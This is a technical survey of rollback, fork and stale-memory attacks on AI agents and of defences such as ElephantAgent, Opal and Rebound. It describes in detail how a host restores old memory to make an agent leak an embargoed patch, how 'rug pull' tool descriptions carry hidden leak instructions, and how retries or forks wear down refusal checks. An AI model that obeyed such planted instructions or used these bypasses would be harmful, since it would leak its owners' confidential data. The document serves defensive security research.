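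Zhi and colleagues also cite a March 2026 report on LangGraph's JavaScript version. According to its title, checkpoint data from one conversation contaminated another when one agent handled several requests at once.

In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions from the MCP standard so that any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that needs to keep data between requests can give the model an explicit "handle", such as a reference to a shopping basket, which the model passes back on the next call. The project found that this works better than hidden session data because the handle is visible to the model, which can use it with several tools.

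The current Model Context Protocol specification requires a request's identifier to differ only from those of the sender's other unanswered requests. A client may therefore reuse an identifier once it has received the answer, so a developer who wants to detect replayed answers needs a separate identifier that never repeats. Handles also require the model to choose the right context, which GPT-5.5 often failed to do in ReplayBench. A server can limit the damage by checking that a handle belongs to the requesting user and task.

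## Agent memory kept on a host that is not trusted

The gateway checks in ReplayBench fail if a host restores old copies of both the gateway's records and the agent's memory. Two designs from 2026 therefore keep a small reference value where the host can't roll it back. ElephantAgent, by Jin and colleagues, protects an agent's instructions and history with a ledger on other machines. Opal protects a searchable store of personal data with a counter on the user's own devices.

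### A restored file and a withdrawn permission

Jin and colleagues tested what happens when a host restores an old version of a project memory file. The file specifies which of two security-review services a coding agent may use, an outside vendor's or an internal one. The two services' tools have identical descriptions, so the agent can learn which is allowed only from the file. The first version approves the vendor. The second withdraws that approval for confidential data and allows only the internal service to receive embargoed patches, which are software fixes the organisation hasn't yet made public.

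The attacker stops the agent, restores its local state from before the withdrawal, and restarts the agent. The user then asks it to submit an embargoed patch to the currently authorised service. The researchers ran this ten times with DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents, and the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent sent the complete patch to the vendor every time.

They also tested a "rug pull", in which a tool provider changes a harmless tool description after the user has approved it, adding hidden instructions to leak internal notes. The unprotected agent leaked the notes in five of ten trials, and the model's training blocked the other five. That training didn't block any of the restores, because the old memory file contained nothing suspicious.

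The researchers then repeated both attacks against five existing defences. One was *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), which signs each memory entry and tracks which earlier entries influenced it. It aims to stop planted text from triggering a sensitive action after the agent has summarised that text in its own words. Another, from *ACE* (2025), protects an agent's plans against malicious third-party apps. The table gives the number of trials out of ten in which protected content leaked.

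| System | What it does | Changed tool description | Restored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness alone | No added defence | 5 | 10 |
| MemLineage | Signs memory entries and tracks their origins | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Checks whether the reasoning drawn from different memories agrees | 10 | 7 |
| Tool pinning | Stores a hash of each approved tool description | 0 | 10 |
| ACE | Checks where a plan would send data and isolates apps | 0 | 10 |
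| Tool Result Parsing | Passes on only the data a task needs | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek Harness with ElephantAgent | Compares memory and tools with an outside ledger | 0 | 0 |

With ElephantAgent, the software stopped before it sent anything to the model or to either review service. There were no leaks in ten trials, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%. The result is stronger evidence than ten trials would usually provide, because the check is ordinary code that compares two values and gives the same answer each time.

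### Why signatures and pinned hashes passed

MemLineage accepted the old memory because every restored entry still had a valid signature. It also records entries in a Merkle tree, but the host must protect the tree's root, and Ouyang and Hou exclude a compromised host from their threat model. Tool pinning failed because the restore brought back the old hashes along with the old policy, so they still matched. Even current hashes might have matched, because the organisation had changed who could receive confidential patches, not the tools.

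A-MemGuard prevented leaks in three of the ten trials because its language model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe for the task. It could not detect that the policy was old, and in the other seven trials the model classified the policy as safe.

The test is demanding for these defences because their developers were mainly concerned with malicious content or apps. Jin and colleagues also had to use a third-party version of MemLineage because the original code had not been released. But neither limitation matters much for the main finding, because none of the five defences compares the restored memory with a reference kept elsewhere.

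### Which memory ElephantAgent covers

ElephantAgent has two parts. The first, the Context Guard, runs with the agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and controls what reaches the model. The second is a ledger on Nimble, the rollback-protection service that Angel and colleagues built from replicated enclaves.

An agent's full context contains too much changing material for the guard to protect all of it, so Jin and colleagues cover only what they call the contextual state:

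- the names, descriptions, data formats and permissions of the agent's tools
- long-term instructions, such as the system prompt and project memory files
- the transcript, including tool results
- the agent's notes and other files that the user has chosen to protect.

The guard converts this material into a standard form, so that the same state always produces the same bytes and different states produce different bytes. It then hashes the result. If *T*ₜ is the tool information after step *t* and *M*ₜ is the memory, the digest is

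*h*ₜ = Hash(*T*ₜ, *M*ₜ).

Changing one word in an instruction file changes the digest. The guard excludes log files in the project folder from the digest because other programs constantly rewrite them. If the agent reads a log file with a tool, however, the contents become part of the protected transcript.

In another test, the host exploited this exclusion by adding a malicious notice to a cached document outside the protected state. The guard's checks passed in all ten trials, and the notice entered the transcript as an ordinary tool result. ElephantAgent can therefore guarantee that the transcript is the latest version, but not that everything in it is trustworthy.

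### Checking the digest before each request

Before the agent handles a user's request, the guard compares its memory with the ledger:

1. It reads the protected material and computes the digest *h*. It takes the step number *t* from its own encrypted records on the host's disk.
2. It sends the ledger a new nonce.
3. The ledger returns its latest step number and digest, with the nonce, under one signature.
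4. The guard continues only if the signature is valid and the nonce, step number and digest all match.
5. The guard keeps the checked material in protected memory, and the agent uses that copy.

Suppose the organisation withdrew the vendor's permission at step 8. If the host restores the state from step 7, the guard computes *h*₇ but the ledger returns step 8 and *h*₈. The host could replay the ledger's reply from step 7, but that reply contains an old nonce. If the host cuts off the connection to the ledger, the guard stops. The last step in the list prevents the host from swapping the file after the guard has checked it.

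ElephantAgent runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains a whole virtual machine. *CVM-Store* (2026), which presents a storage system for such machines, explains that they have no monotonic counters and need an outside party to establish freshness. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) had already described Omega, a platform that puts a trusted counter's value in every entry of an agent's memory log. Jin and colleagues chose a ledger instead of a counter because they also wanted an ordered history that a user could inspect and recover from.

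### Committing a change before saving it

When the agent has finished a request, the guard has to update both the ledger and the host's files. A crash between those updates could leave them different, as with the hardware counters that enclaves use. ElephantAgent handles this as follows:

1. The guard works out what the new state will be, without changing the files, and computes its digest.
2. It saves an encrypted "pending" record that contains this digest and the agent's actions.
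3. It asks the ledger to add the digest as step *t* + 1. The ledger accepts only the number directly after its latest entry and returns a signed receipt.
4. The guard checks the receipt and only then changes the local files.
5. It adds the receipt to its own records and may save a full snapshot of the state.

After a crash, the guard compares the pending record with the ledger. If the ledger is still at step *t*, the guard discards the pending record, and the user must repeat the request. If the ledger has reached step *t* + 1 with the pending digest, the guard finishes writing the files. The guard follows the same procedure if the ledger's reply is lost, because it can query the ledger for the latest step.

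ElephantAgent's recovery method suits language models much better than Memoir's. Memoir has to rerun an interrupted request, but ElephantAgent can complete a committed update from the actions in the pending record, without asking the model to produce them again.

The order also has a serious limitation, because the agent calls its tools before the guard commits the new state. If the agent pays a refund and crashes before the commit, the refund is missing from its memory after the restart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the request can then repeat the payment, and recommend idempotency keys at the payment service. An agent that needs a strict limit on refunds would have to record each one before paying it, as Apple's passcode store records each guess before checking it, or have the payment service keep the count.

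Forks have a similar limit. Two copies of the agent can start from the same encrypted state, but the ledger accepts only one entry for each step number. The copy whose entry is rejected can't continue, although it may already have used its tools.

### Edits that the user has approved

Users sometimes edit an instruction file themselves. The guard can't distinguish such an edit from tampering, so it prompts the user to approve the file's exact old and new contents. It then checks that the file on disk contains the new version.

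At this point the ledger still has the digest of the old state. When the next request arrives, the guard restores the old text in a temporary copy and checks that copy against the ledger. The agent then works with the new text, and the guard commits the edit together with the results of the request. Nobody can reuse the approval after a later edit, because the old text the approval refers to no longer matches the latest state.

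An edit isn't permanent until the next request succeeds. Until then, its approval exists only in the guard's working memory, and a crash erases it. Someone who has just withdrawn a permission should therefore make another request and confirm that it succeeds before relying on the withdrawal.

### Restoring an agent on purpose

ElephantAgent has a separate recovery procedure for owners who have a good reason to restore old memory, for example after a prompt injection. The guard checks the saved history and gives it to an auditor, who identifies the step where the unwanted material entered. The guard then restores the latest snapshot from before that step and starts a new ledger with it. It also ends the old ledger with an entry that no real state can match, so the host can't bring back the contaminated version later.

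Jin and colleagues tested this in ten sessions of five steps each, with GPT-6 Astra as the auditor. It correctly identified step 3 every time, and the guard restored step 2. The auditor raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions. Each recovery took about 1.8 seconds, not counting the audit.

The auditor's task was easy, with short histories and one kind of malicious notice. A real agent's history may have thousands of steps, and the harmful change may have gone unnoticed for weeks. Recovery also removes every legitimate change made after the chosen snapshot. If the owner has withdrawn a permission since then, recovery restores it, and the owner has to withdraw it again. ElephantAgent can distinguish an authorised restore from an unauthorised one, but it doesn't reapply revocations made after the snapshot.

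### The two security properties and the proof

Jin and colleagues call their main property Contextual State Continuity. They define it by comparing the real agent with an imaginary one that runs on a completely trusted computer. Both receive the same requests, approved edits, and replies from the model and the tools. The imaginary agent passes through states *C*₀, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. The real system satisfies the property if, after *t* completed requests, it gives its agent either *C*ₜ or nothing.

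The comparison doesn't require the model's replies to be good. If a malicious document misleads both agents, *C*ₜ includes the consequences. A second property, Historical Traceability, helps the owner deal with those consequences afterwards. It requires every accepted change to have an authorised place in the recorded history, and every recovered state to be one the agent was once in.

The proof of the main property goes step by step. Suppose the ledger contains the correct digest after *t* requests. If the guard's check succeeds, the local state has that digest, and since nobody can find two states with the same digest, it must be *C*ₜ. The guard then makes the same changes as the imaginary system and commits the result, so the ledger is also correct after *t* + 1 requests. The proof depends on five assumptions:

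- The ledger behaves as Nimble's designers intended and never removes or reorders entries.
- Nobody can forge the ledger's signatures.
- Nobody can find two states with the same digest.
- The guard runs correctly inside its TEE, and the agent can't bypass it.
- The guard is connected to the genuine ledger, and no other program can add entries to the agent's history.

The assumption that the agent can't bypass the guard is probably the hardest to satisfy. The researchers had to examine DeepSeek Harness for every route by which material could reach the model or the saved session. In one case, the harness did other work between checking a tool and using it. In four tests, the researchers changed a tool's definition or code during that gap, and the harness used the changed version every time unless an extra check was added, in which case it never did. Other agent programs may have different routes,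 so developers would have to repeat this examination for each program, and probably after major updates.

The researchers also attacked the guard and its connection to the ledger in 14 ways, ten times each. They altered files, impersonated the ledger, interrupted updates and brought back states that a recovery had replaced. None of the 140 attempts succeeded. These tests are useful evidence that the code follows the design, though the same team chose the attacks and wrote the defence.

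### Small delays in short coding tasks

The researchers measured the delay by running five coding tasks ten times each with and without ElephantAgent. The agents completed every task. The adjusted ratio removes differences in how long the model happened to take.

| Task | Original median time | With ElephantAgent | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a word counter | 8.5 s | 9.2 s | 1.07 |
| Add a median function | 10.1 s | 10.5 s | 1.06 |
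| Add a temperature converter | 9.7 s | 10.5 s | 1.06 |
| Fix a pricing library | 17.1 s | 17.7 s | 1.05 |
| Extend a query engine | 54.0 s | 55.9 s | 1.02 |

ElephantAgent added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds per task. Communicating with the ledger took only about 0.06 seconds, and most of the rest went on hashing and saving the state. The added time was proportionally smaller on harder tasks because the model took much longer while the guard's work increased only slightly.

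The guard hashes the entire protected state each time, so it takes longer as the transcript grows. In a separate test, one step took 45 milliseconds with 733 kilobytes of state and 97 milliseconds with 2.9 megabytes, compared with 22 or 23 milliseconds without protection. The added delay is still small compared with the time a model call takes. Jin and colleagues suggest that a hash chain could reduce it by hashing only what has changed, which would matter more for an agent that runs for weeks.

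The test ledger ran as five processes on two virtual machines in one Alibaba data centre. Three of them shared one machine, so losing it would have removed the majority and stopped the agent. Spreading the ledger over several sites would make it more robust but slower. The delay would matter less for agents than for databases, which may write thousands of times a second. *CVM-Store* speeds up database-style storage by grouping writes into "epochs" and contacting the trusted party once per epoch. In its faster mode, a crash can lose up to two epochs of writes.

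### Opal's store of personal data

*Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of memory: the years of emails, documents and meeting notes that an AI assistant may keep for a user. These are too large for an enclave's memory, so Opal stores them in encrypted form on the provider's disk. The provider could still learn a lot from which records the assistant reads for each question, so Opal uses oblivious RAM (ORAM), a technique that makes accesses to different records look the same from outside.

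Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory layer for Google's private cloud service in September. Kaviani and colleagues used this layer as the model for the main system they compared with Opal. That system loads a user's whole encrypted store into the enclave for every request. Opal reads only a small part of the store and answered a question in 2.27 seconds, about twice as fast as the comparison system.

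Opal has two ORAM stores, each with a Merkle tree. One store contains embeddings of the user's records, which the assistant uses to search by meaning, and the other contains the text. Because a complete older store still matches its older root, Opal ties both roots to a counter.

### The rollback record

The user's devices hold a secret key and the counter, and send both to the enclave with every request over an encrypted connection. After each request, the enclave creates a rollback record:

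*R* = (*c*, *r*₁, *r*₂, MAC(*c*, *r*₁, *r*₂)).

Here *c* is the counter, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the roots of the two stores. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value somewhat like a signature, except that the same secret key is used to create and check it. The enclave derives this key from the user's secret, so the provider can store *R* but can't change it unnoticed.

Suppose the latest record has *c* = 42, so the user's next request must carry the number 43. If the provider restores the record and both stores from request 30, the authentication code is valid and the roots match, but the enclave will now accept only a request numbered 31. It receives 43 and stops before it reads any personal data.

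Kaviani and colleagues have the user's devices share the counter over a channel the provider doesn't control, such as a direct connection between a phone and a laptop. If the provider kept the counter, even in encrypted form, it could restore an old counter together with the matching old record. If the laptop misses an update, the enclave rejects its next request, and the laptop can get the current counter from the phone and try again.

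This arrangement requires a device to take part whenever the store changes. In the researchers' simulated year, one user added about 257,000 pieces of data, or roughly 700 a day. Many providers would rather collect a user's email on their own servers than involve a phone each time. Kaviani and colleagues note that a service that does this would need another source of freshness, such as public, verifiable random numbers.

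The counter must also survive problems with the devices that hold it. Restoring the user's only phone from a backup rolls back its counter too, so the phone can no longer detect that an equally old memory store is out of date. A second device with the current number would solve this.

### Why a crash can halt Opal

The enclave also keeps working data in its own memory, including the search index and the information it needs to find records in the ORAM stores. It saves an encrypted checkpoint when it removes an inactive user's data from memory, but not necessarily after every request.

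If the last checkpoint was at request 40 and the enclave crashes after request 42, the working data from the last two requests is lost. The checkpoint is genuine, but it no longer matches the stores and the rollback record, which are at request 42. Accepting the stores from request 40 too would allow the rollback that Opal is meant to prevent. The enclave can't distinguish a provider that has lost the newer data from one that is hiding it, so it halts that user's store.

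More frequent checkpoints make it less likely that a crash will halt a store. In the tests with many users, the enclave saved and removed each user's data after every request, so little time passed between a change and its checkpoint. But each checkpoint took up 49 megabytes, which would be a lot to write after every short message. A provider that keeps active users' data in memory avoids some of this work but risks halting more stores in a crash. PALÆMON makes a similar choice but assumes backup power and a second instance. Users would find it a serious nuisance if a personal assistant's memory stopped working after a server failure.

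### What Opal's theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the enclaves and chooses two equal-sized sets of personal data and a series of paired requests. Opal runs with one set and its matching requests, and the attacker tries to work out which set it is. The theorem states that no practical attacker can guess noticeably better than chance. The attacker also has only a negligible chance of making Opal accept a wrong result, including one based on an old store.

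The paired requests must match in the features that Opal doesn't hide, such as message length and whether the user is asking a question or adding data. The theorem doesn't cover request timing. It assumes that the enclaves are secure, that the cryptographic tools work and that the devices' counter never goes backwards. The proof also relies on an earlier proof for the ORAM stores.

Kaviani and colleagues measured Opal's accuracy, speed and cost, but didn't report a rollback test like the one for ElephantAgent, so the evidence for Opal's freshness is mostly the proof. Their speed figures cover the whole system and don't show how much time the rollback record adds. It probably adds little, since the check compares a few short values while each question involves two calls to a language model.

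### Crashes and refusals of service in the two designs

| | ElephantAgent | Opal |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the reference | A group of enclaves on other machines | The user's devices |
| What it covers | Tool descriptions, instructions, transcript and selected files | Personal data and its search index |
| After a crash | The guard completes or discards the interrupted update | The store halts if the crash lost changes made since the last checkpoint |
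| What the owner must do | Approve the first state and later edits | Have a device send the next number with each request |
| How a host can stop it | Block the ledger or delete local records | Block requests, delete data or cause a badly timed crash |

ElephantAgent suits an agent that works overnight, because the owner doesn't have to be online for each step. But the owner has to trust the enclaves that run the ledger, and the agent can't work if most of them are down. Opal has no enclaves to maintain, and it keeps its number only on the user's phone, where the provider can't change it. Opal treats all of a user's devices as one client, so a single up-to-date device is enough, whereas LCM needs a majority of clients to confirm an operation.

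Both designs depend on the security of the TEE that runs the agent or the memory service. An attacker who breaks into it could ignore the check or read the keys. Kaviani and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the inside of the enclave, and they list several known attacks of this kind on the type of hardware they used.

Neither design determines which of two records in the latest memory is valid. Shen and colleagues found that a store can return a withdrawn permission without any attack. That store would still pass both designs' freshness checks.

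A host can always refuse service, because it owns the disk and the network connection and can delete the memory or never start the agent. Neither design prevents this, and both stop the agent rather than let it run with old memory. That is sensible for payments and confidential files, but stopping can also do harm if the agent's job is to raise an alarm or renew a certificate before it expires.

A refusal can also leave the user to decide whether to accept the stored files. If the host deletes ElephantAgent's local records, the current session ends, and the user must approve the remaining files before a new session can start. The new ledger then treats the approved files as the latest state. If the user approves an old instruction file without noticing that it still names the outside vendor, the vendor regains its permission.

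## What the cases show about limits, approvals, refusals and revocations

An outdated refund count and an old file that still names a former vendor need different protection. An agent needs the latest instruction to respect a withdrawn permission, but it needs the total that all of its copies have paid so far to respect a daily limit. A copy can have the newest memory of its own branch and still lack that total.

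| | What somebody must remember | What a rewind or fork does | Where the record has to live | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | How many actions all copies have taken | A rewind lowers the count, and each fork gets the rest of the allowance | With the service that carries out the action, or in a counter the host can't reset | The iPhone 5c's passcode count and Signal's PIN guesses |
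| One-time approval | Whether anybody has used it | A rewind makes it look unused, and each fork can use it once | In a list kept by the service that accepts it | The deletion approval that Zheng and colleagues reused |
| Revocation | The latest decision about the permission | A rewind brings the permission back, and a fork may never learn of the withdrawal | Outside the host, with a check whenever the agent relies on the permission | The vendor file that Jin and colleagues restored |
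| Refusal | The request, the answer and the number of tries | A rewind erases the answer, and each fork is another try | Outside the session, under the requester's identity | LangGraph's ignored "no" |
| Promise | What the agent promised, to whom and by when | A rewind removes the obligation from memory, and forks can make conflicting promises | In a shared list of commitments | The meeting invitations in the DART test |

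Researchers have demonstrated the failure for limits, approvals and revocations, and have shown or proved that an outside record prevents it. The evidence for refusals and promises is much weaker, and those cases are closer to illustrations.

### Limits and one-time approvals

A one-time approval is a limit of one, so the arithmetic of the refund example applies to it too. If *n* copies start from a save in which the approval is unused, they can use it *n* times. For example, 16 LangGraph processes answered the same pause and performed the approved action 16 times.

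Copies of an agent can exceed a limit together even when each has up-to-date information. Suppose the payment service has paid four refunds today and two copies read the total at the same moment. Both correctly read four, and each issues another refund, which brings the total to six. The service therefore has to check the limit and raise the count in a single step that only one copy can complete at a time. Khan's repair for LangGraph works this way.

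If the copies can't contact a common service for every refund, the owner can divide the allowance between them, giving three refunds to one and two to the other. The total then stays within five however the copies run. This only helps with forks, because rewinding either copy restores its share.

Recording an action before taking it is also safer for limits. An agent that counts a refund and crashes before paying it wastes a fifth of the day's allowance, but one that pays first and crashes before counting may exceed the limit. Likewise, if a service marks an approval as used and then crashes, usually the worst result is that a manager has to approve the action again.

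### Refusals and repeated attempts

If someone restores an agent to a point just before it refused a request, there may be no evidence anywhere that it refused. A repeated payment at least appears twice in the bank's ledger.

Suppose a shop's agent checks refund requests for fraud, and the check wrongly passes a fraudulent request 5% of the time. If each try is independent, the chance that the check catches the request ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that it passes at least once is therefore

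1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

| Tries | Chance that the request passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |

A limit of three tries would keep the risk at 14%, but only if the count survives a restore. If the count is stored in the agent's memory, the requester can have the agent restored after the second refusal and start again from zero, much as Skorobogatov did with the iPhone 5c. The requester could also have the agent forked into ten copies that each consider the request once, so that no copy has a count above one.

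Making the check more accurate is a poor substitute for counting tries outside the agent's memory. To keep the overall risk at 5% over ten tries, the check could be wrong only about 0.5% of the time per try, and the requester could still raise the risk above 5% by trying a hundred times.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the check's errors are independent. If the 5% consists of particular requests that the check always passes, repeating a refused request achieves nothing, and the overall risk stays at 5%. Most checks by language models probably fall somewhere in between. Ten tries of an identical request therefore have at most a 40% chance of success when the average error rate is 5%. Someone who learns from each refusal and rewords the request might do better.

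Wu and colleagues, who describe this retry amplification, don't measure how often a restored model accepts something it has refused. Khan's finding that LangGraph ignored a later "no" is closer to evidence that a refusal can be undone, although a person made that refusal. LangGraph lost the refusal on the first attempt, so the result didn't depend on a lucky retry.

An outside count is safer when it groups attempts by requester and action, for example all of one customer's attempts to get a refund for one order. If the service counts attempts per session, the requester can reset the count by opening a new session, and if it counts identical messages, by changing one word. The service also needs a way to reopen a case, because a manager may reasonably refuse a payment on Monday and approve it on Tuesday when the missing invoice arrives. An authorised person should make and record that decision,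 whereas a restore can erase Monday's refusal.

A refusal in a chat product isn't necessarily final. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* describes a feature that let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end a conversation as a last resort in extreme cases. The user could then send no new messages in that conversation, but could immediately start another, or edit or retry earlier messages to take the conversation in a different direction.

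After a model ends a conversation, the user can edit an earlier message and start a new branch from there. Ending the conversation therefore closes only one branch and doesn't limit how many times the user can try again. That seems reasonable for a chat product, where a user could otherwise lose weeks of useful conversation over one bad exchange. But a developer who wanted a refusal to still apply after an edit would have to record it for the whole account.

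### Promises to third parties

Ding and colleagues include open commitments in an agent's persistent state and argue that outside commitments should remain traceable to the records that authorised them. A rollback can break that link. Suppose the shop's agent emails a customer to promise a refund of the delivery fee by Friday, and the host then restores the agent from that morning's copy. The agent no longer has any record of the promise, so it does not issue the refund by Friday, even though the customer still has the email.

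An idempotency key can catch the second request if an agent forgets a payment and tries to pay again, but an agent that forgets a promise usually does nothing, so there is no second request to catch. After a fork, two copies of an agent can promise the last free appointment to different customers, and each promise looks reasonable given the memory of the copy that made it. The scheduling agent in the DART test had a similar problem, because a restored search could choose a new time after the invitations for the old one had gone out.

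The obvious remedy is to record each promise in a list outside the agent before sending it, and to have the program load that list at every start. If the agent crashes after recording a promise but before sending it, the list will contain a promise that nobody received, which is easy to correct. If there are several copies of the agent, each would also need to reserve an appointment in a shared calendar before promising it.

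The customer's email is a useful second record. A customer who mentions the promise can reveal that the agent's memory is out of date, much as SUNDR's clients can expose a fork by comparing what the server has shown them. But customers have their own interests, and may not mention a promise they no longer want. They may also present a promise after releasing the shop from it, and even a signed email proves only that the agent once made the promise, not that it still holds.

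An owner who wants to take a promise back also has to send another message, and perhaps offer compensation. A restore can't do either.

### Revoked permissions that memory systems still return

Keeping the latest record somewhere safe isn't enough if the agent also receives an older one that contradicts it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen and colleagues measured how often this leads to a harmful choice when nobody attacks or restores the memory. They wrote nine scenarios, each with an old record that permitted or ordered something harmful and a current policy that forbade it. In one, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. They tested five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) with nine language models and ran each scenario ten times per model.

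When the researchers stored the old policy already marked as revoked, Graphiti still returned it by default. Mem0 returned it only after they switched off its default filter. In these two setups, agents chose the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). With mem0's filter on and the same data, agents made no harmful choices in 810 trials.

The researchers then tried several defences on the two setups:

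| Defence | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A filter that checks the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction helped little because nothing in the model's input showed which policy had been replaced. The filter on actions did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which no real system would have. Rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer.

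These percentages depend on scenarios the researchers wrote, and only one of the two setups used default settings. The comparison with and without the filter is stronger evidence, because the data and models were the same.

A filter can remove a revoked record only if the system has marked it as revoked. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in four of the nine scenarios, Zep did so in six, and the other three systems never did. Zep doesn't pass the mark on to applications, so they can't filter by it.

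Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares contradictory records and withholds the older one. In one system, an early version had no dates and estimated each record's age from its position in the search results. It withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful choices from 0% to 100%. When the later version can't establish which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

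### Conclusions that outlive the revoked record

Agents often save their decisions, and a decision based on a revoked policy can become a new, unflagged record. Shen and colleagues tested this in Graphiti by storing harmful decisions and then giving related tasks to new agents, with the filter on. When they stored each decision as an explicit record, the new agents made the harmful choice in 72% to 83% of runs. The rate was 8% to 13% when the decisions went through Graphiti's normal intake, mainly because Graphiti discarded most of the decisions.

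A second agent that reads the same memory isn't an independent reviewer either. In another test, a reviewing agent answered its own question about the policy without seeing the first agent's proposal. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent made the harmful choice, the reviewer made it too. Even when the first agent saved nothing, the reviewer matched 82% of its harmful choices, because the reviewer's own search returned the revoked policy. Filtering every agent's searches reduced the rate to zero.

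### Agents that don't check for updates

Another approach is to link each memory to its source, so that the agent can check whether the memory is still current. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested whether agents choose the right sources when they can't check them all. Each agent inherited six one-line memories and could open two source records. According to one memory, a discount had driven customers away and the company must not use it again. A newer record had lifted this restriction, and any agent that opened the memory's source would see that it had been lifted. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

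Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened the relevant source in only about one episode in five. After the restriction had been lifted, the models still followed it in 77.3% of episodes, and in 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a similar test about choosing a supplier. In the main run, all 32 agents that opened the source and saw the newer record made the decision it supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't open it.

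Nakayashiki then replaced one of each agent's two choices with the relevant source. Decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The experimenter knew in advance which memory was out of date, so this isn't a practical remedy. A more practical remedy was a single sentence telling agents to prioritize memories that state a limit on an option they are considering. In a test with three such memories, this instruction raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points. Showing the date of the latest source record made little difference to which sources agents opened.

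The outdated memory here was a restriction, so most of these agents were too cautious, whereas the agents in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* did things that were no longer allowed. In another part of the experiment, which is closer to a harmful rollback, Nakayashiki removed the restriction from the memory while it was still in force, as would happen if somebody restored a copy from before the company imposed the restriction. The agents then opened the source in about 70% of episodes, but still made the prohibited choice in 21% of episodes in the main run and 23% in the repeat.

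These results are a good reason to have ordinary code check permissions before the agent acts. For every payment, the code can look up the few records that govern it, so it doesn't have to choose among all the agent's memories. The version numbers tested in *TRAP* are one way to do this.

### The need for rollback after poisoning

Forbidding rollback altogether would make it hard to repair a poisoned memory, because deleting the planted entry may not be enough. Ding and colleagues list raw logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and learned skills among the places where deleted material can remain. The saved decisions in Graphiti show that an agent's conclusions can remain too.

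Restoring a state from before the attack removes all of this, as long as the restore covers every place where the agent keeps state. It also removes any revocations, refusals and counts recorded since then. ElephantAgent leaves it to the user to enter these again, and an owner who is dealing with an intrusion may not remember to do so.

The conflict is much smaller if the owner stores the two kinds of record separately. The owner can then restore last week's notes, summaries and plans, but should leave counts, used approvals, withdrawals, refusals and promises as they are. If the attacker has also changed one of these, for example by withdrawing a legitimate permission, the owner can add a correction and keep the old entry visible.

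Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works. Only 27 of them, or about 6%, offer a rollback mechanism, whereas 269 deal with retrieving memories. The share offering rollback was zero before 2025 and 9.5% in 2026.

Even the figure of 27 combines three different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an external effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think it almost certainly overstates how many works can undo external effects. They also found no work in their collection that reported how often recovery succeeded or how much overhead it added. Jin and colleagues report both for ElephantAgent, but only for short sessions.

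The survey covers a selection of research, so the 6% doesn't measure how many agents in use can return to an earlier state. Many commercial agents can, but they generally lack a rule about which records a rollback may change.

### Rollback as a new, logged step

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents Rebound, a system that blocks unauthorised rollbacks and lets authorised people perform legitimate ones. Rebound is designed for cloud software, where administrators often have to return to an earlier release after a faulty update. Conventional monotonic-counter protection gives them no secure way to do this, because it treats every old version as an attack.

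Rebound never moves its history backward. If an instruction file is at version 8 and the owner wants the text of version 5, Rebound creates version 9 with that text. Versions 6 to 8 stay in the history, and the counter goes up as it would for any other change.

A trusted program called the reference monitor handles every change. It maintains a catalogue of all versions, a list of named snapshots and an audit log. Each is a Merkle tree to which the monitor can only add entries. If *H*ᵥ, *H*ₛ and *H*ₗ are the roots of the three trees, the monitor computes

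*R* = Hash(*H*ᵥ ‖ *H*ₛ ‖ *H*ₗ)

and seals *R* together with the current counter value. A rollback then works as follows:

1. An authorised person asks for a snapshot or for particular versions.
2. The monitor checks that these are in the catalogue covered by the latest *R*, and that nobody has marked them as ineligible.
3. It records the intended rollback in the log.
4. It adds new versions with the old content and a note of where that content came from.
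5. It records that the rollback is complete, computes a new *R*, and seals it with a higher counter value.

The single value *R* in Rebound prevents what Burke and colleagues call a second-order rollback attack. Suppose an administrator wants to restore a good release, and the host supplies an old list of snapshots with its genuine old seal. The administrator might then choose a release that the company has since withdrawn because of a security flaw. The attack fails because the old list doesn't match the latest *R*.

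Owners can also rule out a version permanently. The monitor adds a marker called a tombstone and then refuses any request to restore that version. The stored content can then be deleted to save space, while the log still shows that the version existed and was withdrawn.

If the machine crashes during a change, recovery raises the counter by two, so a half-finished state prepared for the next counter value can never become valid. Choosing a recovery state can still be difficult when the host presents several candidates. Burke and colleagues leave the rules for that choice to future work.

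Rebound can roll back selected objects, so if it were applied to an agent, it could restore the notes from before a poisoning without changing the permissions. If one file contained both, the owner could put a tombstone on every version that names the former vendor. This would keep the permission from returning, but it would also block the useful notes in those versions.

Rebound doesn't determine who should be allowed to roll back what. A dishonest administrator with rollback rights can still restore an old permission, though the log will record who did it. The owner of an agent that moves money would probably want a second person to approve any rollback that affects permissions.

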